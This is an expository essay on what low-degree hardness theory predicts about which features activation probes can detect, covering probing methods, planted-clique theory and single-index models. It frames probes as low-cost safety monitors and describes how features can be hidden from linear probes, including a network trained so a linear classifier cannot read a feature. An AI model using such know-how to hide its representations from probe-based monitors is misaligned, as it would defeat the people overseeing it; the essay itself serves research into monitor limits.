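# What low-degree hardness theory predicts about the limits of activation probes

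## Activation probes and what it means for a feature to be hidden from them

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a property of a neural network's input or state from the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers train probes to learn what a language model represents about a text. Developers also use them as monitors that need little compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), which combine linear probes with separate classifiers. A probe used as a monitor fails if the network represents the relevant property in a form that the probe cannot read.

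Low-degree hardness theory is part of average-case complexity, the study of how hard computational problems are on random inputs. Researchers check whether any low-degree polynomial of the data can distinguish data with a hidden structure from data without it. If none can, they predict that no efficient algorithm will detect the structure, even when it is present. A similar prediction about activations would identify features that whole classes of probes cannot detect, before anyone trains a probe. Whether the theory applies to activations depends first on what it means for a feature to be hidden.

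### Activations, features and linear probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). The width d is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. A feature is a property, usually a yes-or-no one, that somebody wants to read from this vector, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense or whether the user's request is harmful. Training classifiers to read features was popular between 2016 and 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes early studies that looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in a layer's activations.

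The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, and it outputs yes when the score is positive. A researcher trains it on activations with known labels, without changing the network. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns each score s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the label is yes, then adjusts w and b to lower the average loss. The loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

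Suppose d = 2 and the feature is past tense. Two past-tense sentences have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two present-tense sentences have (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With w = (0, 0) and b = 0, the probe gives every sentence a probability of one half, and the average loss is 0.693. One gradient step of size 1 moves w to (0.5, 0.5) and leaves b at 0. The scores are then 1.5 for both past-tense sentences and −0.5 for both present-tense ones, so the probe classifies all four correctly, and the average loss falls to 0.338.

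Now put the four activations at the corners of a square, and let the feature be that both coordinates have the same sign. The answer is yes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can read this. The scores of the two yes corners add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive; the scores of the two no corners also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. Yet the product of the two coordinates gives the answer every time. A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1 in the coordinates of the activation, and the product is a polynomial of degree 2. This number is the probe degree, and here it makes the difference between a feature that is invisible and one that is plain. (When Lee and Kondor buried the same pattern in 64 dimensions, their linear probe stayed at chance.)

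### Why "hidden" needs a limit on the probe

For a fixed network, an activation is a function of the text up to that point, so it cannot carry more information about any property of the text than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed this for BERT, an early transformer model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They measured information by Shannon's mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), which is how much knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T. If no two sentences share the same activations, a sentence's activations carry exactly as much information about T as the sentence does.

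Pimentel and colleagues assumed that activations are unique. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the standard design of current language models. With probability one over the random starting weights, and after any finite number of training steps, different prompts give different activations at the last token. The proof requires smooth activation functions and exact real numbers. Coarse rounding can give two prompts the same activation, but the researchers found no such case in billions of comparisons on six models. They also gave an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt one token at a time, trying entries of the vocabulary until the activation it computes matches the observed one. The algorithm needs the activations at every position of a layer, and they left open whether the prompt can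 be recovered efficiently from the last activation alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computing the correct answer, which is unique.

A probe without limits could therefore reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then compute the property from the text. Its success would not show that the network had learned the property, because the probe would do just as well on a network with random weights. Nothing about the input is hidden from such a probe, so a feature can be hidden only relative to a stated class of probes.

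### Ways of limiting or pricing a probe

Much of the literature on probing deals with how to set that limit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from linguistic structure. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's extra tenth of a point is poor evidence about ELMo because the network is far better at memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*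 (2026) adapts the technique to check that probes on a chain of reasoning detect more than a step's position.

Another approach measures the size of the probe in bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who must transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. The sender can save bits by sending a probe that predicts the labels, but the total code length includes the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its mistakes. A two-hidden-layer probe reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on the matching control task, but the code lengths were much further apart, at 85 and 470 kilobits. A second coding method retrains the probe on growing portions of the data instead of sending it, so features that a probe learns from few examples get shorter codes. This method gave 96 and 515 kilobits. *Enhancing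 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists both methods as standard.

The most general proposal changes the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of permitted predictors. They write H_V(Y | X) for the smallest expected loss that any member of V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) for the smallest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

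I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors, it reduces to the share of variance that a linear regression explains, which is the form *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though no processing can increase its mutual information with the plans. The layers of a network can likewise turn a property that no linear probe could read from the input into one that a linear probe reads easily. When V contains every function, however, two representations are equally useful if each determines the other,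 as *Conditional probing* (2021) observes.

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that if the aim is to estimate mutual information, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. The argument is correct for that aim, but by their own theorem the mutual information is the same for the activations as for the sentence, so it cannot show what the network has contributed. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of ease of extraction.

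Stricter tests than probing run into the same trouble. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher maps the activations to the algorithm's variables, transplants the value of a variable from one input to another, and checks that the network's output changes as the algorithm would require. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task, provided that:

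- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- no two inputs share an activation at any layer;
- every output can be produced from every layer;
- the network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's variables.

The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples of a task that involves identifying which of two named people receives an object, even in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only in a fully trained model.

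### Polynomial degree as a measure of complexity

Each of these schemes still requires the researcher to choose a family of probes. Lee and Kondor derived one from a consistency requirement. If two models give identical output scores on every input, any property that can be read from one model's behaviour can also be read from the other's, so an ideal probe for one model should have a counterpart for the other. Which probes meet this requirement depends on how far the two models' activations can differ.

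At the final layer, we can work out exactly how the activations of two models with the same output scores can differ. The first model computes its scores by multiplying its activation h by a readout matrix Λ, which has one row for each possible next token. Let the second model have activation h* and matrix Λ*, with Λ*h* = Λh for every input. Assume that both models have width d, that the first model's activations span all d dimensions, and that both matrices have rank d. Then for any d linearly independent rows of Λ, the corresponding rows of Λ* are also independent. Solving these d equations for h* gives h* = Gh, with the same invertible matrix G for every input. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the activations may also differ by a fixed shift, so that h* = Gh + c. This is an affine change of coordinates, which can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the cloud of activations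 but cannot bend it.

Whether a simple probe can read a feature should not depend on which of these coordinate systems we use. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a function f(h) belongs to the family of probe scores, so does f(Gh + c) for every invertible G and every shift c. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that it is a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. The scores are then exactly the weighted sums of finitely many fixed functions. Their classification theorem states that the only families that meet both requirements, apart from the family containing only zero, are the polynomials of degree at most ℓ, for ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

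The proof starts with shifts. A finite-dimensional family that is closed under shifts can contain only polynomials, exponentials (including sines and cosines, which are complex exponentials) and products of the two. Stretching the coordinates rules out the exponentials, because it turns e^x into e^(2x), e^(3x) and so on, and no finite list of functions generates all of these. Only polynomials remain. Linear mixing of the coordinates then turns any one term of degree ℓ into every other term of that degree, and differentiation, which is a limit of shifts, supplies the lower degrees.

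Degree is a natural measure of complexity because an affine change of coordinates never alters it. Other measures of simplicity lack this stability. The number of terms, for example, depends on the choice of axes as well as on the feature. The probe h₁h₂ has one term, but a rotation by 45 degrees turns it into (h₁² − h₂²)/2, which has two. In thousands of dimensions, a general change of axes turns one term into millions.

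The assumptions are narrow, however. No two separately trained models agree exactly in their outputs, but Lee and Kondor have an approximate version, in which a small average difference in scores forces the final activations to agree up to a linear map, with an error that grows as the smallest singular value of the readout matrix shrinks. The restriction to the final layer matters more, because researchers often probe earlier layers. Lee and Kondor's own safety monitors use activations from three quarters of the way through each model. They acknowledge that the symmetries of middle layers may be weaker, richer or only approximate. In those layers, the choice of degree is a sensible convention, but the theorem does not require it. The theorem also depends on the probes forming a linear space. Neural-network probes with one hidden layer of fixed width are closed under affine changes too, since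 their first layer of weights can absorb G and c. They fall outside the theorem only because the sum of two such networks generally needs twice the width, so they do not form a linear space.

Degree has a steep price in parameters. A polynomial probe of degree ℓ on d coordinates has as many coefficients as there are ways to choose ℓ things from d + ℓ. For d = 4,096 the counts are:

| Probe degree | Coefficients |
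|---|---|
| 1 | 4,097 |
| 2 | 8,394,753 |
| 3 | 11,470,030,849 |

A probe's degree limits what it can express, but the number of parameters it needs also depends on how its form is restricted. A full cubic probe on Mistral-7B would have more coefficients than the model has parameters. A quadratic probe on the same model needs only 12,292 parameters if its degree-2 part is a single product of two linear scores, and an affine change of coordinates preserves this form.

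### Existence, learning and detection

Even for a fixed class of probes, a feature can be hidden in three senses. It is hidden in the existence sense if no probe in the class reads it, in the learning sense if such a probe exists but no efficient procedure can find it from labelled activations, and in the detection sense if one cannot tell, without labels, that the activations contain the structure at all.

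Suppose that each of the d coordinates of an activation h is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and that the feature is present exactly when w·h is positive, for some unknown direction w of length 1. Then a perfect linear probe exists, and a good one is easy to learn from labelled activations. If y is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, the average of yh over N labelled activations points along w with length about 0.8, plus random error of length about √(d/N). With d = 4,096 and N = 100,000, the error is about 0.2, and a probe that uses this average as its weights is right about 92% of the time. Detection without labels, however, is impossible, even with unlimited data and computing power, because the activations are distributed the same way in every direction and so contain no information about w. If the activations with the feature and those without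 it instead formed two separate clumps, the activations would be more spread out along w, and enough unlabelled ones would reveal the direction.

Low-degree theory is fundamentally about detection. It compares a planted distribution P, which generates data with the hidden structure, to a null distribution Q, which generates data without it. Its central quantity, the low-degree advantage, measures how well polynomials of bounded degree separate P from Q. The degree here is the dataset degree, meaning the polynomial's degree in all the numbers of the collected dataset at once, including any labels. It differs from the probe degree even in this small example. The finished probe has degree 1 in a single activation, but each of its weights is an average of label-coordinate products and so has degree 2 in the dataset.

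## The low-degree method and the conjecture behind it

### A clique hidden in a random graph

Researchers developed low-degree theory on planted problems, in which a structure is hidden in otherwise random data. The best known is the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph on n vertices, in which each pair is joined by an edge independently with probability 1/2. Planting a clique means choosing m of the vertices at random and joining every pair among them. The task is to tell from the graph alone whether a clique was planted.

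A random graph contains cliques even when none is planted. A given set of m vertices forms one with probability 2^(−m(m−1)/2), and there are fewer than n^m such sets, so the expected number of cliques of size m is below n^m · 2^(−m(m−1)/2). For any fixed ε > 0, this goes to zero once m exceeds (2 + ε) log₂ n, so a clique of that size was almost certainly planted. Cheng Mao (2025), in *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs*, also proves that if m is below (2 − ε) log₂ n, no test is reliable, however long it runs. For a million vertices, the threshold of 2 log₂ n is about 40.

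In a random graph with a million vertices, finding a planted clique of 40 by brute force would mean checking about 10^192 sets of vertices. Counting edges is much faster. Planting a clique of m vertices adds about m²/4 edges, because about half of its pairs were already connected, while the number of edges in a random graph on n vertices has a standard deviation of about 0.35n. A clique of 4,000 therefore adds four million edges, or 11 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. A clique of 200 adds 10,000 edges, or 0.03 standard deviations, which is too few to detect this way. Better algorithms work down to m of order √n, here about a thousand, and it is widely conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm goes much lower. The range from 40 to roughly 1,000 is called a statistical-computational gap, because the graph contains enough information to identify the clique but no known efficient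 algorithm can find it.

Nobody can yet prove that such a gap is real. Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019) point out in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* that current techniques could not prove it even assuming P ≠ NP, because that assumption concerns the hardest inputs, not typical ones. Researchers instead prove that particular classes of algorithms fail, and the low-degree method does this for polynomials.

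### The low-degree advantage

A test takes one dataset Y, drawn from either the planted distribution P or the null distribution Q, and outputs "planted" or "null". It strongly detects the structure if the probabilities of a false alarm under Q and a miss under P both go to zero as the problem grows. With unlimited computing time, the best test thresholds the likelihood ratio L(Y) = P(Y)/Q(Y). For the planted clique, computing L means averaging over every possible clique location, which is far too slow. The low-degree method replaces L with its best approximation by a polynomial of limited degree.

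Write E_P and E_Q for averages under the two distributions and Var_Q for the variance under Q. The low-degree advantage is

Adv_D = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q(f),

where the maximum runs over all polynomials f of degree at most D in the entries of Y. The edge count is a polynomial of degree 1, and its ratio is the number of standard deviations by which planting shifts it. So for the clique of 4,000 in a million vertices, Adv₁ is at least 11.

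To find the maximum, note that L converts averages under Q into averages under P, since E_P[f] = E_Q[L·f]. Shifting and scaling f does not change the ratio except possibly in sign, so let f have mean 0 and variance 1 under Q. The ratio is then simply E_Q[L·f]. Let L_D be the polynomial of degree at most D that is closest to L in mean squared distance under Q. The remainder L − L_D is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree at most D, so replacing L with L_D leaves the average unchanged. Subtracting 1 from L_D also leaves it unchanged, because f has mean 0. What remains is E_Q[(L_D − 1)·f], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is largest when f is proportional to L_D − 1. Hence

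Adv_D = ‖L_D − 1‖, where ‖g‖² = E_Q[g²].

The advantage is thus the norm of L − 1, where L is the likelihood ratio, after dropping all terms above degree D. If the full norm ‖L − 1‖ is bounded, no test can achieve strong detection.

When the entries of Y are independent under Q, one can often compute the advantage by hand as a sum. For graphs, code an edge as +1 and a missing edge as −1, and let φ_α be the product of the entries in a set α of vertex pairs. Under Q these products have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so Adv_D² is the sum of (E_P[φ_α])² over all sets α of between 1 and D pairs. Under P, once the clique is fixed, φ_α equals 1 if every vertex touched by α is in the clique. Otherwise, at least one entry in the product is still a fair coin flip, so φ_α has mean 0. E_P[φ_α] is therefore the probability that every vertex touched by α is in the clique, which is at most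 (m/n)^v if α touches v vertices.

There are fewer than n^v ways to choose the v vertices, so the sets that touch exactly v vertices together contribute at most g(v)·(m²/n)^v, where g(v) counts the ways of drawing at most D edges on v given vertices. If m is at most n^(1/2−ε), then (m²/n)^v is at most n^(−2εv). Cheng Mao shows that g(v) grows too slowly to offset this as long as D is much smaller than (log n/log log n)², so the advantage goes to zero, which gives the efficient limit. If the degree is unlimited, g(v) can be as large as 2^(v(v−1)/2), and the same bound goes to zero when m is below (2 − ε) log₂ n, which gives the information limit.

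### Why degree stands for running time

A polynomial of degree D in n variables has at most about n^D terms, so adding them up takes about n^D time. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins proposed that for typical planted problems, no other algorithm with that running time does better than these polynomials, give or take logarithmic factors in the exponent. The idea came from the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of increasingly powerful and slow optimisation methods. Researchers trying to prove that these methods fail on the planted clique problem kept finding that the proof depended on whether the low-degree advantage stayed bounded.

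Kunisky and colleagues checked the correspondence on the spiked tensor, an array of n^p numbers made by adding standard normal noise to a signal of strength λ built from n random signs. They found that the advantage stays bounded when λ is below a constant times n^(−p/4)·D^(−(p−2)/4), and grows without limit when λ is above a larger constant times the same expression. For p = 3, raising the degree D 16-fold halves the signal strength that polynomials need. When D is a power of n, known algorithms that run in time n^D succeed at the predicted strength, up to logarithmic factors.

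By this count, polynomial time should correspond to constant degree, but predictions normally use a degree somewhat above log n because of spectral methods, which build a matrix M from the data and threshold its largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is not a polynomial in the entries of M, but the trace of M^(2t) is, and it equals the sum of the 2t-th powers of the eigenvalues. Suppose M has 4,096 rows and the hidden structure pushes one eigenvalue to 1.1 while the rest stay between −1 and 1. The 88th power of 1.1 is about 4,400, so that eigenvalue contributes more to the trace of M^88 than all the others together. The required power grows with the logarithm of the matrix size. A polynomial-time spectral method whose matrix entries have constant degree is therefore close to a polynomial of degree O(log n), and a bound on the advantage must hold beyond that degree to rule the method out.

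Low-degree polynomials are also linked to statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function of one sample, such as "is the first coordinate positive?", and receives the function's average without seeing any samples. An adversary chooses the error in that average, up to about the error that N samples would leave. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler and colleagues, 2020) proves that hardness results of the two kinds nearly coincide for problems with many samples. If a statistical query algorithm succeeds with far fewer than 2^(r/2) queries, each as accurate as N/3 samples would allow, then some polynomial of degree at most r² in 4Nr samples has a ratio above 1. In the other direction, if a polynomial of degree r in N samples distinguishes P from Q, then the statistical dimension is at most exponential in r for some sample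 size up to N. Most lower bounds on the number of queries are derived from the statistical dimension, so no strong lower bound follows from it when it is small.

The theorem requires that no function of very high degree can distinguish P from Q using only a few samples. The planted clique problem, in which the whole graph is a single sample, violates this condition. The single query "does the graph contain a clique of size m?" solves the problem, although no low-degree polynomial does. When the coordinates are independent under Q and a few samples are not enough to solve the problem, adding a little noise usually makes the condition hold. A dataset of thousands of activations is much more like this many-sample setting than like a single graph.

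### Hopkins's conjecture and its conditions

Hopkins turned the heuristic into a precise conjecture. In its most common form it concerns graphs on n vertices, and it predicts that no polynomial-time test strongly detects the structure if:

- under Q, every pair of vertices has an edge with probability one half, independently of the rest;
- P is symmetric, in that relabelling the vertices does not change it;
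- before the test sees the planted data, each entry is replaced with some fixed probability by a fresh draw from Q;
- the advantage stays bounded up to some degree D of at least (log n)^(1+c), for a constant c > 0.

Songtao Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the polynomial-time version stated here. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) had already refuted the version that covers longer running times.

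Applying the theory to other data requires knowing why each condition is there. The added noise stops algorithms that need equations to hold exactly, such as Gaussian elimination, from working. Without symmetry, P could be the distribution of a random codeword from an error-correcting code. Every small group of the codeword's bits can look like fair coin tosses, yet a decoder quickly recognises the codeword, even after some corruption. Independence under Q matters because, in examples with dependent entries cited by Songtao Mao, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix separates two distributions that low-degree polynomials cannot. The degree has to exceed log n because of spectral methods, although Kunisky and colleagues observed that in many problems any slowly growing degree gives the same answer.

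Hopkins limited the number of distinct variables in each term, rather than the total degree, so that the class would include algorithms that first apply a complicated function to every entry. This makes a lower bound formally stronger, but Kunisky and colleagues knew of no natural problem in which it changed the prediction.

Now that the general conjecture has been refuted, how strongly a bounded advantage suggests hardness depends mostly on the method's record. Its predictions agree with the best known algorithms for the planted clique, for finding communities in random networks, for the spiked tensor and for sparse principal component analysis (the search for a direction of high variance with few nonzero coordinates). This agreement is good evidence for similar problems but weak evidence for problems with a lot of algebraic structure, where most of the known failures occur.

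### What a bounded advantage proves

Some consequences of a bounded advantage need no conjecture. The most direct is that if Adv_D stays bounded, no polynomial of degree at most D strongly separates P from Q. A polynomial strongly separates P from Q if the gap between its averages under the two distributions is much larger than its standard deviation under either distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, thresholding such a polynomial halfway between the averages gives a reliable test. A bounded Adv_D rules out strong separation because, by definition, the gap divided by the standard deviation under Q cannot exceed the advantage.

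A test, however, thresholds a score, and so does a probe. A score can have the same average under two distributions but cross a threshold much more often under one of them. Suppose a score x is standard normal under Q, while under P it takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The averages of x, x², x³, x⁴ and x⁵ are the same under both distributions, so no polynomial of degree 5 or less in x has any advantage. Yet a test that outputs "planted" whenever x², a polynomial of degree only 2, is below 0.0001 detects the structure two thirds of the time and raises a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Noise defeats this test by smearing out the three values, which is one more reason for the noise condition.

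Kunisky and colleagues partly closed this gap. They considered data whose entries under Q are independent standard normals or fair coin flips, and a polynomial f of degree r whose average under P is at least A. Suppose that under Q the absolute value of f reaches a lower level B with probability at most ½·3^(−4tr), for some whole number t. Then ‖L_D‖ is at least ½·(A/B)^(2t) at degree D = 2tr. The proof applies a standard inequality on the tails of low-degree polynomials to f^(2t). For example, if a linear score meets these conditions with A = 2B and t = 5, then ‖L_D‖ is at least 512 at degree 10. If ‖L_D‖ is smaller than 512 at that degree, no linear score meets them.

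The theorem rules out only tests that almost never raise a false alarm. In this example, it applies only if the score reaches B under Q less than about once in seven billion draws. The matching theorem for spectral methods is similarly limited to those whose failure probability shrinks faster than every power of 1/n. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand might be quite useful in practice, and neither theorem rules one out.

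Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, studied the whole distribution of the score. They compared distributions by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance goes to zero for a score's two distributions, no rule based on that score, threshold or otherwise, can tell them apart. They proved three theorems, all for planted data with noise added at a fixed rate ε.

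The strongest one concerns lists of n yes-or-no values. Let the values be independent under Q with a fixed probability of yes, and let P be unchanged by any reordering of the list. If D is at least a constant times (log n)/ε, the distance between Q and the noisy P is at most a constant times Adv_D²/ε² + 1/(ε²√n). So when the advantage vanishes, no test succeeds, even with unlimited time. The result relies mainly on the symmetry of P, which makes the probability of a list depend only on its number of yes values.

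For lists of n standard normal numbers, Hsieh and colleagues ruled out every test based on symmetric polynomials, which stay the same when any two coordinates are swapped. The result holds for degrees k up to a small constant times log n/log log n, provided that D is at least of order k² log n and the advantage is small enough to offset a factor of k^(k/2). Their third theorem concerns the signed counts of small connected graphs in symmetric matrices with normal entries. For a triangle, the signed count is the sum, over all placements of the triangle in the matrix, of the product of the three entries involved. If the advantage vanishes up to degree log n · log log n, the signed count of any one such graph has nearly the same distribution under Q and under the noisy P.

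This falls some way short of ruling out the algorithms that people use. Hsieh and colleagues note that they would need the result for graphs whose size grows like log n to rule out spectral methods, or even a test that looks at the largest entry of the matrix. We also can't expect the unconditional conclusion of the yes-or-no theorem to hold when the data form a graph or a matrix. For example, a clique of 200 vertices in a graph of a million gives low-degree tests almost no advantage, but an exhaustive search would find it.

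### Activations as planted data

For probes, the dataset Y is the table of collected activations, with N rows and d columns. For 10,000 activations of width 4,096, that is about 41 million numbers. Under Q, the activations have no special direction; in the simplest case, every entry is an independent standard normal number. Under P, one draws a direction u at random, then draws all N activations from a distribution that differs from Q only along u. The planted object is u, the feature's direction, which is the same for all N activations. If the activations have labels, the labels form an extra column, which under Q is independent of the activations.

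Brennan and colleagues set up their testing problems in the same way, with one hidden parameter and many samples that depend on it. They stress that the polynomials may combine all the samples and need not be averages of a function applied to each sample separately. For example, (h₁·h₂)² compares two activations and has dataset degree 4. A probe can't compute such an expression because it takes one activation at a time as input, but a researcher searching for a probe can make such comparisons.

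A bound on the dataset degree therefore concerns the search. Someone who already knows u can use the score u·h, which has probe degree 1, however hard u was to find. So a bounded advantage never shows that no simple probe for the feature exists. Strong detection is also formally separate from estimating u. The two usually become feasible at the same signal strength, but Kunisky and colleagues note that neither implies the other in general, and that the thresholds differ in some problems.

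One simple example is a direction with extra variance. Under Q, let each activation have d independent standard normal coordinates. Under P, let the variance be 1 + λ along a random direction u and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Without labels, the natural method is principal component analysis, which computes the covariance matrix of the N activations and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

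Sampling error makes this harder. Under Q the true variance is 1 in every direction, but with d = 4,096 and N = 10,000 the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is close to (1 + √(d/N))² = 1.64², or about 2.69, because with so many directions some have a large sample variance by chance. A planted direction with λ = 0.5 has a sample variance of about 1.5, so it doesn't stand out. Random matrix theory gives a threshold of λ = √(d/N), which is 0.64 here. Above it, the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to (1 + λ)(1 + d/(Nλ)). With λ = 1 that is 2.82, and the cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and u is about 0.65.

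The low-degree calculation arrives at the same threshold without mentioning eigenvalues. Squaring an average over the unknown u gives an average over two independent random directions u and u′, and for λ below 1 the full likelihood ratio satisfies

‖L‖² = E[(1 − λ²(u·u′)²)^(−N/2)].

When this is expanded in powers of u·u′, the term in (u·u′)^(2j) comes from the polynomials of degree exactly 2j. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly at right angles, and √d·(u·u′) is close to a standard normal number. Substituting its moments gives, for j much smaller than √d,

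Adv_D² ≈ ½x + ⅜x² + (5/16)x³ + …, where x = λ²N/d,

with terms up to the power D/2. The coefficients shrink slowly, so what decides the matter is whether x is below or above 1, that is, whether λ is below or above √(d/N). Kunisky and colleagues found the same series for a square matrix of noise with a hidden direction.

In the running example, λ = 0.5 gives x = 0.61, and the advantage levels off at about 0.78 as the degree rises. With λ = 0.8, x is 1.56, and the advantage grows from 0.9 at degree 2 to about 7 at degree 20 and about 50 at degree 40. The resulting linear probe takes its weights from an eigenvector. Approximating an eigenvector means multiplying by the covariance matrix repeatedly, and each multiplication adds 2 to the dataset degree.

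Increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million activations lowers the threshold from 0.64 to 0.064, and collecting that many from a language model is not difficult. A researcher who fails to see a direction at N = 10,000 may only need a larger sample. Principal component analysis also does not identify which feature the direction corresponds to, so someone has to look at the texts that score high and low along it.

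This example has no statistical-computational gap. Below the threshold, the full likelihood ratio stays bounded, not just its low-degree part, so the activations do not contain enough information for any test to be reliable. A gap can appear when we know more about u. In the square-matrix version of the problem, suppose that a constant fraction of u's coordinates, less than roughly 9%, are nonzero. An exhaustive search over sparse directions then succeeds at some signal strengths where principal component analysis fails. Kunisky and colleagues proved that in this range the advantage stays bounded up to any degree much smaller than n/log n, where n is the number of rows. By the rule that equates degree with running time, beating principal component analysis there should take nearly exponential time. If u is sparser still, with around √n nonzero coordinates or fewer, some polynomial-time algorithms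 do beat principal component analysis.

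## A labelled feature that depends on one direction

The extra-variance example used no labels, but a researcher training a probe usually has them, and they can reveal directions that the activations alone do not. The simplest problem of this kind is the single-index model, which extends the earlier example of a feature that is present when w·h is positive. Each activation x again has d independent standard normal coordinates, and its label y depends on x only through the projection z = u·x, where u is an unknown direction of length 1. The label may be any fixed function of z or may include noise. Under Q, the labels have the same distribution but are independent of the activations.

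### The first informative moment

The Hermite polynomials are the standard tool for measuring how a label varies with z. The first four are

h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, h₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

When z is standard normal, the polynomials h_1, h_2, … each have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. The average label at each z is a constant plus a weighted sum of these polynomials, where the weight on h_j is E[y·h_j(z)]. The information exponent is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which this weight is nonzero.

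The examples here are three yes-or-no features, with y = 1 for yes and −1 for no. The first is present when z is positive. Its weight on h₁ is about 0.8, so its exponent is 1.

The second feature is present when |z| is below 0.674, which is true of half the activations. Since z and −z have the same label, every odd-degree weight is zero. But z has variance 0.14 when the feature is present and 1.86 when it is absent, so the weight on h₂ is not zero and the exponent is 2.

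The third feature is present when |z| is between 0.5 and about 1.608. These bounds make the variance of z exactly 1 in both classes, so the weight on h₂ is also zero. The classes first differ in the average of z⁴, which is about 1.4 when the feature is present and 4.7 when it is absent, so the exponent is 4.

### Two features on one axis

A small text classifier, built as an interpretability exercise, stores one feature by sign and another by magnitude on the same axis. It turns a short text into 384 numbers, passes them through a five-layer network and answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour or a country. Linear probes on the second layer, which has width 64, have an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the eight features. The AUC is the probability that a random yes example scores higher than a random no example, so 0.5 is chance. For the country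 feature, the linear probe's AUC is 0.49, but a small neural network reaches 0.99 on the same activations.

A quadratic probe on the eight directions of highest variance reaches 0.97. It depends mostly on a single direction, which has a cosine of 0.87 with the direction of the linear food probe. The square of the food score alone predicts the country feature with an AUC of 0.976. Texts that mention a country have food scores near zero, and other texts have strongly positive or strongly negative scores. The food and country labels are nearly independent in the data, so a correlation between them does not explain this result.

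Training can also make a feature unreadable to linear probes. In a second version, the training penalised the network whenever a linear classifier could read the country feature. The AUC ended at 0.52 for a linear probe but was still 0.97 for a neural-network probe.

### How many labelled activations learning takes

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) showed in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that the sample size depends on a second number, the generative exponent k. This is the smallest j for which the average of h_j(z) among activations with a given label is nonzero for some labels. For yes-or-no labels, k equals the information exponent.

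The low-degree calculation is short. For independent random directions u and u′, let m = u·u′. The average of h_i(u·x)·h_j(u′·x) is m^j when i = j, and zero otherwise. The squared norm of the full likelihood ratio for N labelled activations is therefore

‖L‖² = E[(1 + λ_k²m^k + λ_{k+1}²m^{k+1} + …)^N],

where λ_j² measures how strongly the label is tied to h_j. For a yes-or-no label, it is the squared correlation between them. As before, m is of order 1/√d, so the leading term matters only when N·d^(−k/2) is of order 1, that is, when N is about d^(k/2). (For odd k, positive and negative values of m cancel in the first power, but the square of the term gives the same threshold.) The full norm also includes rare pairs of nearly parallel directions, and these already dominate when N is of order d. An exhaustive search can use that information, but low-degree polynomials cannot.

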